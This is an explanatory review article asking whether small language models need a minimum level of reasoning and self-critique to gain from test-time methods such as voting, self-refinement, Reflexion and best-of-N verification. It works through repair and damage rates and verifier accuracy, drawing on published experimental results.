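# Do small language models need a minimum level of reasoning and self-critique to gain from test-time agentic methods?

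## The methods, the models and what a minimum ability would mean

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the simplest way to use one is to take its first answer. Test-time agentic methods use more computation by having the model plan, criticise, revise, work through possible consequences or call tools over several steps before it answers. They don't change its parameters, the numbers set during training. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, call much of this family "inference refinement", which means improving outputs through search, feedback or self-correction without further training.

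Small models are cheap, and many run on a laptop or a phone, so test-time agentic methods would be very useful if they let ten calls to a small model do the work of one call to a large one. But each method gives the model an extra job, such as judging an answer or predicting what an action will lead to. A model that does this job badly may gain nothing, and it may turn right answers into wrong ones. Some researchers have concluded that a model needs a minimum level of ability to benefit from these methods, while others report large gains for quite small models.

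### One problem, six ways to solve it

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) illustrates its method with a school problem about eggs. A woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each. How much does she make a day? She sells 9 eggs, so the answer is $18. The model's mistakes described below are hypothetical but ordinary.

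A *chain of thought* is a series of intermediate steps that the model writes out before its answer, such as "16 minus 3 is 13, 13 minus 4 is 9, and 9 times $2 is $18." Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got models to do this by putting worked examples in the prompt, eight of them for most of the arithmetic tests. Writing a chain of thought takes a single call to the model. Many current models do it without being asked, and a single chain of thought is the usual baseline for the more elaborate methods.

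*Repeated sampling with voting*, also called self-consistency, draws several chains independently, with some randomness, and returns the most common final answer. Suppose five chains end in $18, $26, $18, $14 and $18. The $26 comes from forgetting the baking, the $14 from pricing the seven eggs she used instead of the nine she sold. The vote goes to $18. In symbols, with answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$, the method returns

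$$\arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a).$$

This procedure relies on correct chains agreeing with each other more than wrong ones do, and on final answers short enough to compare. No step judges the reasoning. Weak models still gain less from it. Wang and colleagues tested it with 40 samples per question on GSM8K, a standard set of school word problems. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 74.4% for PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, and from 4.1% to 7.3% for UL2, which has 20 billion parameters. When a model is right only about one time in 25, the correct answer is seldom its most frequent one.

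*Best-of-N selection* starts from the same samples but has the model choose one, for instance by scoring each solution. If the model can recognise a correct answer, this method can select it even when only one chain reached it, which voting cannot do. One version, sample-and-rank, chooses the text to which the model gave the highest probability. Wang and colleagues found that voting did significantly better than sample-and-rank. They also found that PaLM gave nearly the same probability to all its solutions once they corrected for length, and took this as a sign that the model could not distinguish its right solutions from its wrong ones very well.

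*Self-refinement* works on one draft. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, set out the loop with a single model $M$ in three roles. As generator it writes a first answer $y_0$ to the question $x$. As critic it writes feedback $f_t$ on the current answer, and as refiner it rewrites the answer with the whole history in view:

$$f_t = M(p_{\text{fb}}, x, y_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = M(p_{\text{refine}}, x, y_0, f_0, \dots, y_t, f_t).$$

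The $p$ terms are the prompts that assign the roles. The loop ends when the critic approves the answer or after a set number of rounds, at most four in their experiments. On the egg problem, the generator might answer $26, the critic might point out that this leaves in the four eggs used for baking, and the refiner would then produce $18. But the critic could also approve the $26 or find fault with a correct $18.

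*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) has the model retry the task instead of editing a draft. An actor attempts the task and an evaluator scores the attempt. After a failure, the model writes a short note on what went wrong and stores it in a memory that the actor reads on its next try. In the egg problem, the evaluator would return only "fail" for the answer $26. The model would have to work out for itself that it had skipped the baking, write that down, and begin again from the 16 eggs.

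In *simulating outcomes before acting*, the model proposes a few possible next steps, predicts where each would lead and scores the predictions before committing to one. For example, a model that thinks through multiplying 16 by $2 before doing it can see that this would price eggs the woman never sells. In a survey of agentic reasoning, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the general form as a search over partial lines of thought, guided by an estimate of how promising each one is. The method matters more for an agent that operates a website or a robot than for arithmetic, because a wrong subtraction is easy to undo and some of the agent's actions are not. The model then has to be good at both predicting the result of an action and judging how good that result would be.

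### Where the feedback comes from

All the methods that revise or retry an answer depend on some signal that it is wrong. In *self-correction without feedback*, the only signal is the model's own judgement, as when someone asks it to check its answer of $26 for problems. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) call this intrinsic self-correction in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. *External feedback* adds information the model did not have, from a person, another model, a search result or a program that runs the code. The most helpful kind is an oracle, which has access to the correct answer and signals whether the loop should stop.

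Some systems fall in between. For programming tasks, Reflexion has the model write its own unit tests and then runs them. Running the tests gives an objective result, but their quality depends on the model. On HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, about 1.4% of the solutions that passed these tests were wrong, and Reflexion raised GPT-4's accuracy from 80% to 91%. On a similar set, MBPP, about 16% were wrong, and accuracy fell from 80% to 77%. When Shinn and colleagues removed the tests on 50 hard problems in the language Rust, GPT-4 dropped from 60% to 52%, below its score with no reflection at all. The difference is only four problems, so its exact size means little. Shinn and colleagues plausibly suggest that, without tests, the model could not tell when to leave its code alone and kept making harmful edits.

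### How the question arose

The idea of a minimum ability for these loops goes back to short passages in two of the 2023 papers above.

Madaan and colleagues ran most of their experiments on GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, and then tried Vicuna-13B, an open chat model. Vicuna wrote acceptable first answers but could not reliably produce feedback in the required format. Even when the researchers supplied the feedback, it often repeated its old answer or made up conversation instead of refining the answer. This seems more like a failure to follow instructions than a failure to reason. The researchers guessed that training on conversations had left the model poor at following prompts built from examples. They had also reused the prompts from the stronger models, and thought Vicuna might need more prompt engineering.

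When ChatGPT acted as both critic and refiner on Vicuna's maths answers, accuracy rose from 24.2% to 40.5%. But ChatGPT solved 74.8% of the same benchmark alone, so as refiner it may simply have been solving the problems again. The gain therefore doesn't show that Vicuna lacked only a good critic.

In an appendix, Shinn and colleagues report that StarChat Beta, an open coding model, solved 26% of HumanEval both with and without Reflexion, averaged over eight trials. They concluded that the ability to specify self-corrections is "an emergent quality of stronger, larger models". One model and one benchmark are weak evidence for such a general claim, and the two accuracy figures don't show whether StarChat failed at writing tests, diagnosing errors or repairing the code. Other results in the appendix fit this conclusion poorly. On 100 questions that required looking things up in Wikipedia, Reflexion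 raised the older text-davinci-003 from 30% to 55% and GPT-4 from 39% to 51%, so the weaker model gained about twice as much. In that experiment, the models received feedback after each attempt on whether the answer was correct.

Later in 2023, Huang and colleagues showed that strong models also failed to self-correct. They gave models up to two rounds to correct their answers on GSM8K, with and without an oracle.

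| Model | First answer | Two rounds, oracle stops the loop | Two rounds, own judgement only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5% | – | 90.0% |
| Llama-2-70B | 62.0% | – | 36.5% |

Accuracy in the oracle column could hardly have fallen below the first column, because the loop never changes an answer that is already right. Without that protection, every model lost accuracy. The net change depends on the repair rate (how often a wrong answer becomes right) and the damage rate (how often a right one becomes wrong), each weighted by the initial number of such answers. Llama-2's accuracy collapsed, partly because of the prompt. After one round, it was 43.5% with the default request to report any serious problems and 58.0% with a request to verify the answer and explain, both below its starting accuracy. All the models except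 GPT-3.5 answered only 200 questions each, so small differences in the table are less reliable than large ones.

### Size, age and ability

This was not really evidence about small models, since Vicuna had 13 billion parameters and Llama-2 had 70 billion. In *Punching Above Their Weight*, Sood and Savelka (2026) found papers that put the upper limit for a "small" language model at 5, 9 and 30 billion parameters. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, sets it at about 20 billion, and *Less Is More* (2026), on models inside a mobile app, sets it at 3 billion. Most of these limits reflect memory constraints. By Sood and Savelka's figures, an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 gigabytes at the usual 16-bit precision and half that at 8 bits, while many phones have 8 gigabytes in total. Here, "small" means roughly 10 billion parameters or fewer.

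Size is a much weaker guide to ability than it seems, because training has improved so quickly. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, so guessing scores 25%. GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out in 2023, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen team reports 76.2% for Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 4B* dates to March 2026. GPT-4 is almost certainly many times larger, though OpenAI has never published its size. Sizes are known for Google DeepMind's Gemma models, and its *Gemma 4* page lists 58.6% for a new model with an effective 4 billion parameters and 42.4% for the previous generation's 27-billion-parameter model.

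So a result about "a 13B model" from 2023 does not carry over to a 13B model today, and probably not to a 4B one either. Qwen3.5-4B writes out long reasoning by default before it answers, so its first answer already includes some of the extra computation that researchers in 2023 had to add from outside. That could leave a reflection loop less to fix. It could also mean that the model has already learned some of the checking the loop requires, and we cannot tell which from the benchmark score.

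A minimum ability has to be a minimum level of a specific skill, such as following the critic's format, spotting an error or correcting one. Below that level, the method either does not improve results or makes them worse. Parameter count is at best a rough proxy for any of these skills, and a worse one when the models come from different years.

### What "threshold" can mean

Even with the skill named, people use the word "threshold" for three claims that can be true or false separately.

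The most modest claim is that a method starts to improve on the model's own first answer at some level of skill. The Vicuna and StarChat results bear on this claim. This comparison also favors the method most, since almost any sensible use of several calls should beat one call.

A more demanding claim is that, above some level, the method beats repeated sampling with voting when both generate the same number of tokens. A model can meet the weaker standard without meeting this one. Huang and colleagues tested multi-agent debate, in which copies of a model read and criticise each other's answers. Debate raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K from 76.7% to 83.0% using nine responses, but a plain vote over nine responses reached 88.2%. (They matched the number of responses, which only roughly matches the number of tokens.) The first two figures alone suggest that the model was capable enough to benefit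 from debate, but the comparison with voting matters more to someone deciding how to use a fixed amount of compute.

The strongest claim about a minimum ability is that models below it gain nothing and models just above it gain a lot. Wei and colleagues made a claim of this type in 2022 about chain-of-thought prompting. They found that it did not help small models, which wrote fluent but illogical steps, and that it brought gains only at around 100 billion parameters. They called the ability emergent. But their PaLM models had 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, and gaps that wide can make a steady improvement look like a jump. Scoring only the final answer adds to this effect. If a problem takes four steps and a model gets each right with probability $p$, independently, it solves the problem with probability $p^4$. Raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.9, which is less than double, raises the chance of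 solving the problem from about 6% to about 66%. A gain that rises smoothly from negative to positive must also cross zero, so finding the crossing point is not evidence of a sudden change.

The more direct evidence comes from experiments that run one method on models of several sizes, replace only the critic or only the refiner, or compare reflection with voting using the same amount of compute. Other studies test methods that simulate actions before taking them, compare whole agent systems on small and large models, or train small models in the skills they seem to lack.

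## When revising an answer raises accuracy

A self-refinement loop raises accuracy only if it corrects more answers than it spoils. If a model initially gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, revision can correct at most 300 answers but could spoil as many as 700.

Let $a$ be the accuracy of the first answers. The loop sends some of them for revision, perhaps because the critic finds fault with them, and leaves the others alone. Let $T$ be the share of wrong answers that it sends and $F$ the share of right ones. Among the answers sent, let $r$ be the repair rate and $d$ the damage rate. Repaired answers then make up $(1-a)Tr$ of all the questions and damaged ones $aFd$, so

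$$\text{gain} = (1-a)\,T\,r \;-\; a\,F\,d.$$

Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, use this formula to ask when a model should revise only the answers it is unsure of. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, derives the case where every answer goes for revision ($T = F = 1$) and stresses that the formula is exact for questions on which the repairs and damages have been counted. It can be wrong when rates from one set of questions are used to predict the result on another. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) had already separated a model's ability to fix wrong answers from its tendency to keep right ones.

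Rearranging the formula gives the condition for a positive gain:

$$\frac{T}{F} \;>\; \frac{a\,d}{(1-a)\,r}.$$

The left side measures how well the loop tells wrong answers from right ones. This ratio is 1 if the loop flags answers at random or revises all of them. For revision to raise accuracy, it must be greater than the right side, which depends on the accuracy of the first answers and on what happens during revision.

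### A worked example

This example assumes a repair rate of 0.20 and a damage rate of 0.10. It compares revising every answer with revising only those flagged by a critic that flags 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. The counts are per 1,000 questions.

| First-answer accuracy | Answers revised | Repaired | Damaged | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | all | 60 | 70 | −1.0 points |
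| 70% | those the critic flags | 36 | 14 | +2.2 points |
| 95% | all | 10 | 95 | −8.5 points |
| 95% | those the critic flags | 6 | 19 | −1.3 points |
| 30% | all | 140 | 30 | +11.0 points |
| 30% | those the critic flags | 84 | 6 | +7.8 points |

At 70% accuracy, revision helps only if the ratio is above about 1.2. Revising everything falls just short of that, while the critic's ratio of 3 is well above it. At 95% accuracy the ratio must be above 9.5, so the same critic, whose ratio is still 3, lowers accuracy. There are then 19 right answers for every wrong one, so even with a modest rate of false alarms, revision spoils more answers than it corrects.

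The stronger model also has little room to improve. A critic that flagged every wrong answer and no right ones would add 6 points at 70% accuracy but only 1 point at 95%. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) similarly point out in *Mind the Gap* that a model that is 99% accurate can gain at most one point, and that its remaining errors are probably subtle.

This helps to explain why GPT-4 lost accuracy on GSM8K when Huang and colleagues asked it to correct its own answers without feedback. Reitich reexamined their first-round figures, in which GPT-4 fell from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183. Only 9 answers were wrong to begin with, so GPT-4 repaired between 0 and 9 answers and damaged between 8 and 17 right ones. It therefore lost accuracy even though it kept at least 91% of its right answers. The published totals are consistent with any repair rate from 0 to 100%.

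### Why a weak model would ever fail

In the bottom rows of the table, a model with 30% accuracy gains 11 points by revising every answer. Using the critic reduces this gain because it keeps wrong answers from being revised when revision would have repaired them. If every model had the same repair and damage rates, the weakest models would gain the most, and a minimum ability requirement would make no sense.

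So when a weak model loses accuracy by revising, its repair and damage rates must be worse. Suppose it repairs only 3% of its wrong answers and damages 30% of its right ones. If it starts at 30% accuracy, revising every answer lowers accuracy by 6.9 points, and a critic would need a $T/F$ above 4.3 for revision to raise accuracy.

A useful baseline is a model that ignores its first answer and solves the problem again from scratch. If all the questions are equally hard for it, its repair rate is $a$ and its damage rate is $1-a$. Revising everything then gains exactly nothing, since the second set of answers is no better than the first. If it re-solves only the answers that a critic flags, the gain is

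$$a(1-a)(T-F).$$

With the critic from the table, that comes to 10 points for a model that is right half the time, but only 1.9 points for a model at 95%, and also 1.9 points for a model at 5%. The strong model has few errors to repair. The weak one has plenty, but a fresh attempt seldom repairs them. (If some questions are much harder than others, the gain is smaller still, because re-solving rarely changes the result on the very easy and very hard ones.)

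Whether revision raises accuracy depends on how well the model spots its errors, how often it can fix them, how often it leaves right answers alone, and how many answers it got right in the first place. The same model can gain from revision on a hard benchmark but not on an easy one, so no single parameter count separates the models that gain from those that don't. In Chen and colleagues' measurements, the smallest models lacked a reliable enough signal of which answers were wrong, while the more capable ones had too little room to improve.

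### Repeating the loop

Many loops run for several rounds. If a model revises everything each time, with the same two rates, its accuracy changes from one round to the next according to

$$a_{n+1} = (1-d)\,a_n + r\,(1-a_n),$$

and it settles at $r/(r+d)$ wherever it started. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived this result and tested it on eight models, five of them with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They measured the rates in a single round, predicted the next few, and found that the real curves followed the predictions closely over five rounds. When they set the starting accuracy artificially high or low, the final accuracy came out the same.

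With the rates from the table, the limit is 67%. A model that starts at 30% rises to 41% and then 49%, while one that starts at 70% falls to 69% and then 68%. Revising every answer helps only a model that starts below its own limit, and extra rounds cannot take it past that limit. A small model could therefore improve steadily for several rounds and still level off at a low accuracy.

Yang and colleagues prompted the models by just asking the question again, a much simpler procedure than a loop with a separate critic and refiner. Their result supports treating the rates as constant across rounds of that procedure, but not applying them to another model, prompt or set of questions.

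### The rates do not stay put

A more accurate model can repair a smaller share of its errors. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy repaired only 16.7% of its errors, compared with 26.8% for GPT-3.5 and 29.1% for a Claude model. The likely reason is that a strong model already gets the easy questions right, so its remaining errors are on hard ones. The DeepSeek model's repair rate is also uncertain because it made few errors.

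In the same experiment, GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors when asked to look for them. The Claude model detected 10.1% but repaired more, so a model can evidently repair an error that it fails to report. In the formula, $T$ therefore has to be the share of wrong answers that the loop actually sends for revision, which may be quite different from the share the model identifies in a separate test.

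In selective revision, moving the confidence cut-off changes the mix of answers that get revised. The less confident wrong answers may be harder to repair, in which case moving the cut-off changes $r$ and $d$ as well as $T$ and $F$. The gain formula still holds at each cut-off, but Chen and colleagues note that a single break-even ratio applies to all of them only if $r$ and $d$ stay roughly constant.

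Reitich's experiments show how far the rates can move when the question or the input changes. One of them gave a model another model's worked solution and had it solve the same 500 arithmetic problems again:

- Llama 3.2, which scored 83.8% alone, fell to 67.4% after seeing Mistral's solutions. It repaired 32 answers and damaged 114.
- Mistral, which scored 34.6% alone, rose to 85.2% after seeing Llama's solutions. It repaired 263 answers and damaged 10.

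Mistral's final score is barely above Llama's unaided score, so Mistral may have done little more than copy Llama's answers. Its high repair rate would then mostly reflect Llama's ability. In a second experiment, on Python exercises, Llama 3.2 revised 357 programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them when it saw only its own program and 100 when it also saw material written by Mistral. Question difficulty also matters. When Reitich used rates averaged over five levels of arithmetic difficulty to predict accuracy on new problems, the average error was 0.8 points if the mix of levels stayed the same and 7.1 points if all the problems came from one level.

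Anyone running a small model therefore needs to measure how often revision fixes wrong answers and how often it spoils correct ones, using their own task and prompts. A published repair rate for "an 8B model" is of little use.

### Choosing among samples

Best-of-N selection avoids damage in the sense above, since it doesn't rewrite anything. It has its own version of the problem, though, because the verifier will accept some wrong candidates. Let $p$ be the chance that a candidate is right, and let the verifier accept right candidates at a rate $t$ and wrong ones at a rate $f$. The chance that an accepted candidate is right is

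$$\frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}.$$

A verifier that accepts right answers with probability $t = 0.9$ and wrong ones with probability $f = 0.2$ multiplies the odds of being right by $t/f = 4.5$, whichever model it checks. A weaker model starts with worse odds, so its accepted answers are still less likely to be right. If a model is right with probability $p = 0.2$, then in 1,000 candidates the verifier accepts 180 of the 200 right answers and 160 of the 800 wrong ones, so 53% of the accepted answers are right. If $p = 0.6$, it accepts 540 right answers and 80 wrong ones, so 87% are right.

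More samples don't change this. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact chance of success when a system draws $N$ samples and submits one at random from those the verifier accepts:

$$S_N = \frac{p\,t}{q}\left(1-(1-q)^N\right), \qquad q = p\,t + (1-p)\,f.$$

With its verifier, the weaker model reaches 18% accuracy from one sample, 38% from three and 52% from ten. More samples add almost nothing, although the chance that at least one of the ten is right is 89%. The stronger model reaches 60% from a single sample without a verifier, and the weaker model cannot match that with any number of samples unless its verifier improves.

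(With one sample, the verifier makes the weaker model slightly worse, 18% instead of 20%, because it sometimes rejects a right answer and there is no other to submit. Iyengar found the same effect in a software agent, whose success rate fell from 32.5% to 25.1% when a language model screened its only attempt.)

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, looked for this ceiling in real programs. They used the original tests of HumanEval and MBPP as the verifier, and much larger sets of hidden tests to check which accepted programs really worked. They drew at least 200 samples per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often. For several models, even the programs that passed the original tests were right less often than a single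 unchecked program from GPT-4o, so no amount of resampling could close the gap.

They also explain why later samples are worse than early ones. Their simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval divides the tasks into easy ones (58%), which the model gets right 87% of the time, and hard ones (42%), which it gets right 13% of the time. The tests accept every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. If the tests reject the first attempt, the chance that the task is hard rises from 42% to 83%, because the model would probably have solved an easy task. After two rejections, the next program is more likely to be a wrong one that passes (21%) than a right one (15%).

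Whether to make that third attempt depends on how much harm a wrong program does. If a wrong program does no more harm than no program, the system should keep sampling, and on these figures its accuracy would eventually rise from 56% to about 72%. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the system should stop after two attempts. In the real data, when Stroebl and colleagues set the harm at four times the benefit, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they examined.

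### Errors that depend on the model

The comparison above gave both models the same $f$, which was unfair to the weaker one in one respect. Iyengar measured how often the original HumanEval tests accept wrong programs from 17 models. The rate rises with ability, and was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B and 31% for GPT-4o. A strong model's mistakes tend to be nearly right, and nearly right programs often pass simple tests. Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but they measured a different quantity, the share of passing programs that are wrong. That share falls with ability because strong models write so few wrong programs.

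The difference matters a good deal for small models. Suppose a model is right one time in ten on every task, and the tests accept all its right programs. Its ceiling would be 26% if the tests also accepted 31% of its wrong programs, but 88% if they accepted only 1.5%. The ceiling is real, but an estimate that uses a stronger model's $f$ will put it much too low.

The formula for $S_N$ also favours repeated sampling because it treats every question as equally hard, when real questions vary in difficulty. In Iyengar's data, Llama-3-8B solved problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If that were its chance on every problem, ten attempts would produce at least one right answer for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

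Asking more judges often fails too, because judges tend to accept the same wrong answers. In one set of maths problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted as correct by at least six of eight language-model judges. Using the majority verdict from nine judgements instead of a single judgement therefore barely changed accuracy on that set, although it added 4.8 points on GPQA with 64 samples per question.

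Weak models are less likely to answer correctly at first, so they can gain the most from a verifier that makes different mistakes from their own. *T1* (2025) gives small models tools to filter out wrong solutions, and proves in a toy case with two possible answers that rejecting wrong answers more reliably raises best-of-N accuracy.

### Boosting a weak model

A more hopeful theory borrows from boosting, a classical technique in machine learning that combines many predictors, each only slightly better than chance, into one accurate predictor. Galanti (2026), in *Agentic Systems as Boosting*, describes a version for language models that he developed with four colleagues. At each step of a task, the model proposes $k$ possible moves. It then makes $m$ calls as a critic, to throw out bad moves, and $n$ calls as a comparator, to choose between the survivors. The chance of a bad step is at most

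$$B + R_k + k^2 e^{-\beta m - 2n\sigma^2}.$$

$B$ is the chance of a blind spot, a case where the model would never propose a good move. $R_k$ is the chance that it could have proposed one but didn't in $k$ tries, and it shrinks as $k$ grows. The last term is the chance that the critic accepts a bad move and the comparator picks it. It depends on $\beta$, which reflects how readily the critic rejects bad moves, and on $\sigma$, the comparator's advantage over random guessing.

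This comes close to a precise statement of minimum ability, and the minimum is very low. As long as the model sometimes proposes a good move and judges slightly better than chance, enough calls will bring the error down to the level set by its blind spots. But the number of comparisons needed grows with $1/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the model's margin over chance, so a slight margin could be useless in practice. A model that picks the better move 52% of the time needs a hundred times as many comparisons as one that picks it 70% of the time.

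The theory also assumes that the ability to judge moves already exists. Galanti and his colleagues prove that drawing more proposals cannot create this ability, because on some tasks good and bad moves can't be distinguished without an external check, such as a test or a proof checker. The bound also assumes that critics never reject a good move and that errors in repeated judgements are independent, but the errors of Iyengar's eight judges were clearly not independent.

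The experiment used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs with hidden tests. A single attempt solved 67.0% of the tasks. Generating eight proposals and choosing among them with critics and comparators solved 76.4%, about the same as a single attempt by much stronger models such as Gemini 3 Pro. A perfect selector would have reached 79.0% with the same eight proposals, so the system achieved roughly 78% of the available gain. But GPT-5.4 nano is weak only compared with frontier models, since it fixes two-thirds of these bugs on the first attempt, and it also had visible tests and other automatic checks. On the remaining 21% of tasks, none of the eight proposals was right, so even a better critic could not have found a correct one.

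## One method tried on models of different sizes

One way to look for a minimum ability is to try the same method on different models and see where the gain disappears. Song and colleagues did this in December 2024 with 21 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They concluded that self-improvement requires a minimal level of instruction following and reasoning, which the smallest models they tested lacked.

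### The generation–verification gap

The method in their experiment is a filter. A model answers the same question many times, judges each answer and discards the ones it judges badly, without rewriting anything. The *generation–verification gap* is the accuracy of the answers that remain minus the accuracy of all the answers. If $J$ is expected accuracy, $G$ is the model that writes the answers and $G_V$ stands for those answers that a verifier $V$ lets through, then

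$$\text{gap}(G, V) = J(G_V) - J(G).$$

Self-improvement is the case in which $G$ and $V$ are the same model.

For a single question, the gap follows from the earlier formula for accepted answers in best-of-N selection. If an answer is right with probability $p$, and the verifier accepts right answers at a rate $t$ and wrong ones at a rate $f$, then

$$\text{gap} = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(t-f)}{p\,t+(1-p)\,f}.$$

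This is positive whenever the model accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, so a model that judges slightly better than chance gains something.

On the 1,320 test questions of GSM8K, each model wrote 128 answers per question and judged each answer once. The researchers tried several ways of judging. In one, they compared the probabilities that the model gave to the words "Correct" and "Incorrect". In others, the model wrote a short justification and then a verdict or a score out of ten. They also ran a knockout tournament between pairs of answers. Counting different cut-offs, there were eight settings per model. All the models were base models, which have not had the further training that turns them into assistants.

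Song and colleagues write that the gap was zero or negative under nearly all verification methods for Qwen-1.5 0.5B, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B, but their full results show this only for Qwen-1.5 0.5B.

| Model | Accuracy | Settings with a positive gap | Gap with scores out of ten | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5 0.5B | 11.3% | 2 of 8 | −0.01 points | 0.4 points |
| Llama-2 7B | 11.6% | 7 of 8 | 0.3 points | 2.3 points |
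| Qwen-2 0.5B | 26.2% | 7 of 8 | 0.6 points | 4.6 points |
| Qwen-1.5 1.8B | 32.8% | 5 of 8 | 1.0 points | 3.1 points |
| Qwen-2 1.5B | 48.8% | 8 of 8 | 2.8 points | 6.1 points |

The three models did gain when they had to write a justification, but always by less than 1 point. They gained more from comparing the probabilities of the two words, but that method was erratic at every size. It lowered Qwen-2 0.5B's score by 6.6 points at one cut-off, and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 model's score by 5.6 points at another.

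The experiment supports a weaker claim than the paper makes. The smallest models gained almost nothing from written checks, but Qwen models with 1.5 to 1.8 billion parameters already gained about 1 to 3 points.

The study also leaves open which skill the smallest models lacked. Llama-2 7B has 14 times as many parameters as Qwen-1.5 0.5B but about the same accuracy, so parameter count is not an adequate explanation. Poor reasoning might be, but the scoring prompt also told the model to give the lowest score to any answer without a certain phrase, which tests instruction following. The most common score was ten out of ten for every model whose scores the researchers plotted.

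### Does judging improve with size?

Song and colleagues also report that, for some verification methods, the *relative* gap rose roughly in line with the logarithm of pretraining compute, the amount of calculation used in a model's initial training. To get the relative gap, they divide each question's gap by $1-p$, the room left for improvement, and then average the results. With scores out of ten, the relative gap rose from 1.6% for Qwen-2 0.5B to 10.0% at 1.5 billion parameters, 13.7% at 7 billion and 14.3% at 72 billion. The ordinary gap for the same four models was 0.6, 2.8, 2.0 and 2.1 points, with no trend above 1.5 billion parameters.

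The rise in the relative gap is weaker evidence of better judgement than it looks, because the relative gap (the formula above divided by $1-p$) grows with $p$ even when $t$ and $f$ stay the same. For example, a poor verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones has a relative gap of 1.2% on questions that the generator gets right 10% of the time, 5.9% at 50% and 9.1% at 80%. Models with more pretraining are usually more accurate, so their relative gap would tend to rise even if they were no better at judging.

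A better test keeps the answers fixed and changes only the verifier. Song and colleagues did this within the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families, and larger verifiers produced larger gaps. When they kept the verifier fixed and changed the generator, the gap shrank as the generator grew, which they attributed to errors that are harder to detect. Judging seems to improve with scale, but a larger model checking its own answers also has to judge more difficult mistakes.

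The trend is less reliable in models that have had further training, which are the ones people mostly use. The relative gap rose consistently in the chat versions of Llama-2, though there were only three of them, but not in the chat versions of Qwen-1.5 or the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen-2.5. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that further training reduces a model's ability to improve its own answers but makes verification between model families more useful.

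The task matters at least as much as model size. On four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, filtering raised Qwen-2 72B's accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8%, while Qwen-2 7B solved 2.1% and gained nothing. The smaller models' failure to improve surprised Song and colleagues, because checking a completed grid only requires looking for repeated numbers. They suggest two possible explanations, that the smaller models lacked the reasoning to check a grid and that most models had probably seen maths solutions checked during training but not Sudoku solutions. They call their analysis mostly post hoc. Large models did not always gain, since Llama-2 70B and Llama-3 70B both lost a little accuracy.

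In *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, transformers with only a few million parameters did better at multiplication and Sudoku when they checked their own steps. These models were trained on those tasks and couldn't use ordinary language, so the results are weak evidence about prompting a chatbot. But the results do rule out a general minimum parameter count for useful self-checking.

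On trivia questions, filtering added less than 1 point at any size in the Qwen-2 family, including 72 billion parameters. Song and colleagues reason that a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found a more complicated relationship in *The Future of Facts*. They taught invented facts to two models from each of four families, one with 3 to 4 billion parameters and one with 11 to 14 billion. The models learned to recognise a correct fact before they could produce it, but the difference usually disappeared with more training. A model can therefore be useful for checking facts it has seen a few times and add nothing for facts it has seen very often or never.

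### Tests on newer small models

Filtering is one of the easier jobs to give a small model, because a bad judgement can't introduce a new mistake as it can in Self-Refine. In *Entrospect*, Yan, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested Self-Refine with four models, compressed to 4 bits per parameter, on 600 competition problems from the MATH benchmark. They concluded that the loop does not reliably help models with 10 billion parameters or fewer. They also tested their own redesigned loop.

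| Model | Chain of thought | Self-Refine | Entrospect |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 91.3% | 88.5% | 98.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.8% | 73.0% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.7% | 44.3% | 80.5% |
| GLM-4 9B | 65.8% | 56.8% | 69.7% |

Self-Refine did worse than a single chain of thought with all four models, though on 200 questions about spotting false answers it scored about the same with three of them and 11 points lower with the smallest. Yan and colleagues tested no model above 9 billion parameters, so their results cannot show that larger models would have done better. The smallest model was also the most accurate on MATH, presumably because it was trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model.

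Entrospect has the model list its suggestions separately, calculates how much each one reduces the model's uncertainty about the rewritten answer, and passes only the best suggestion to the refiner. The loop stops when two successive answers have nearly the same meaning, as measured by a separate text-comparison model. Replacing this stopping rule with five fixed rounds lowered performance on MATH by 1.8% to 8.9%.

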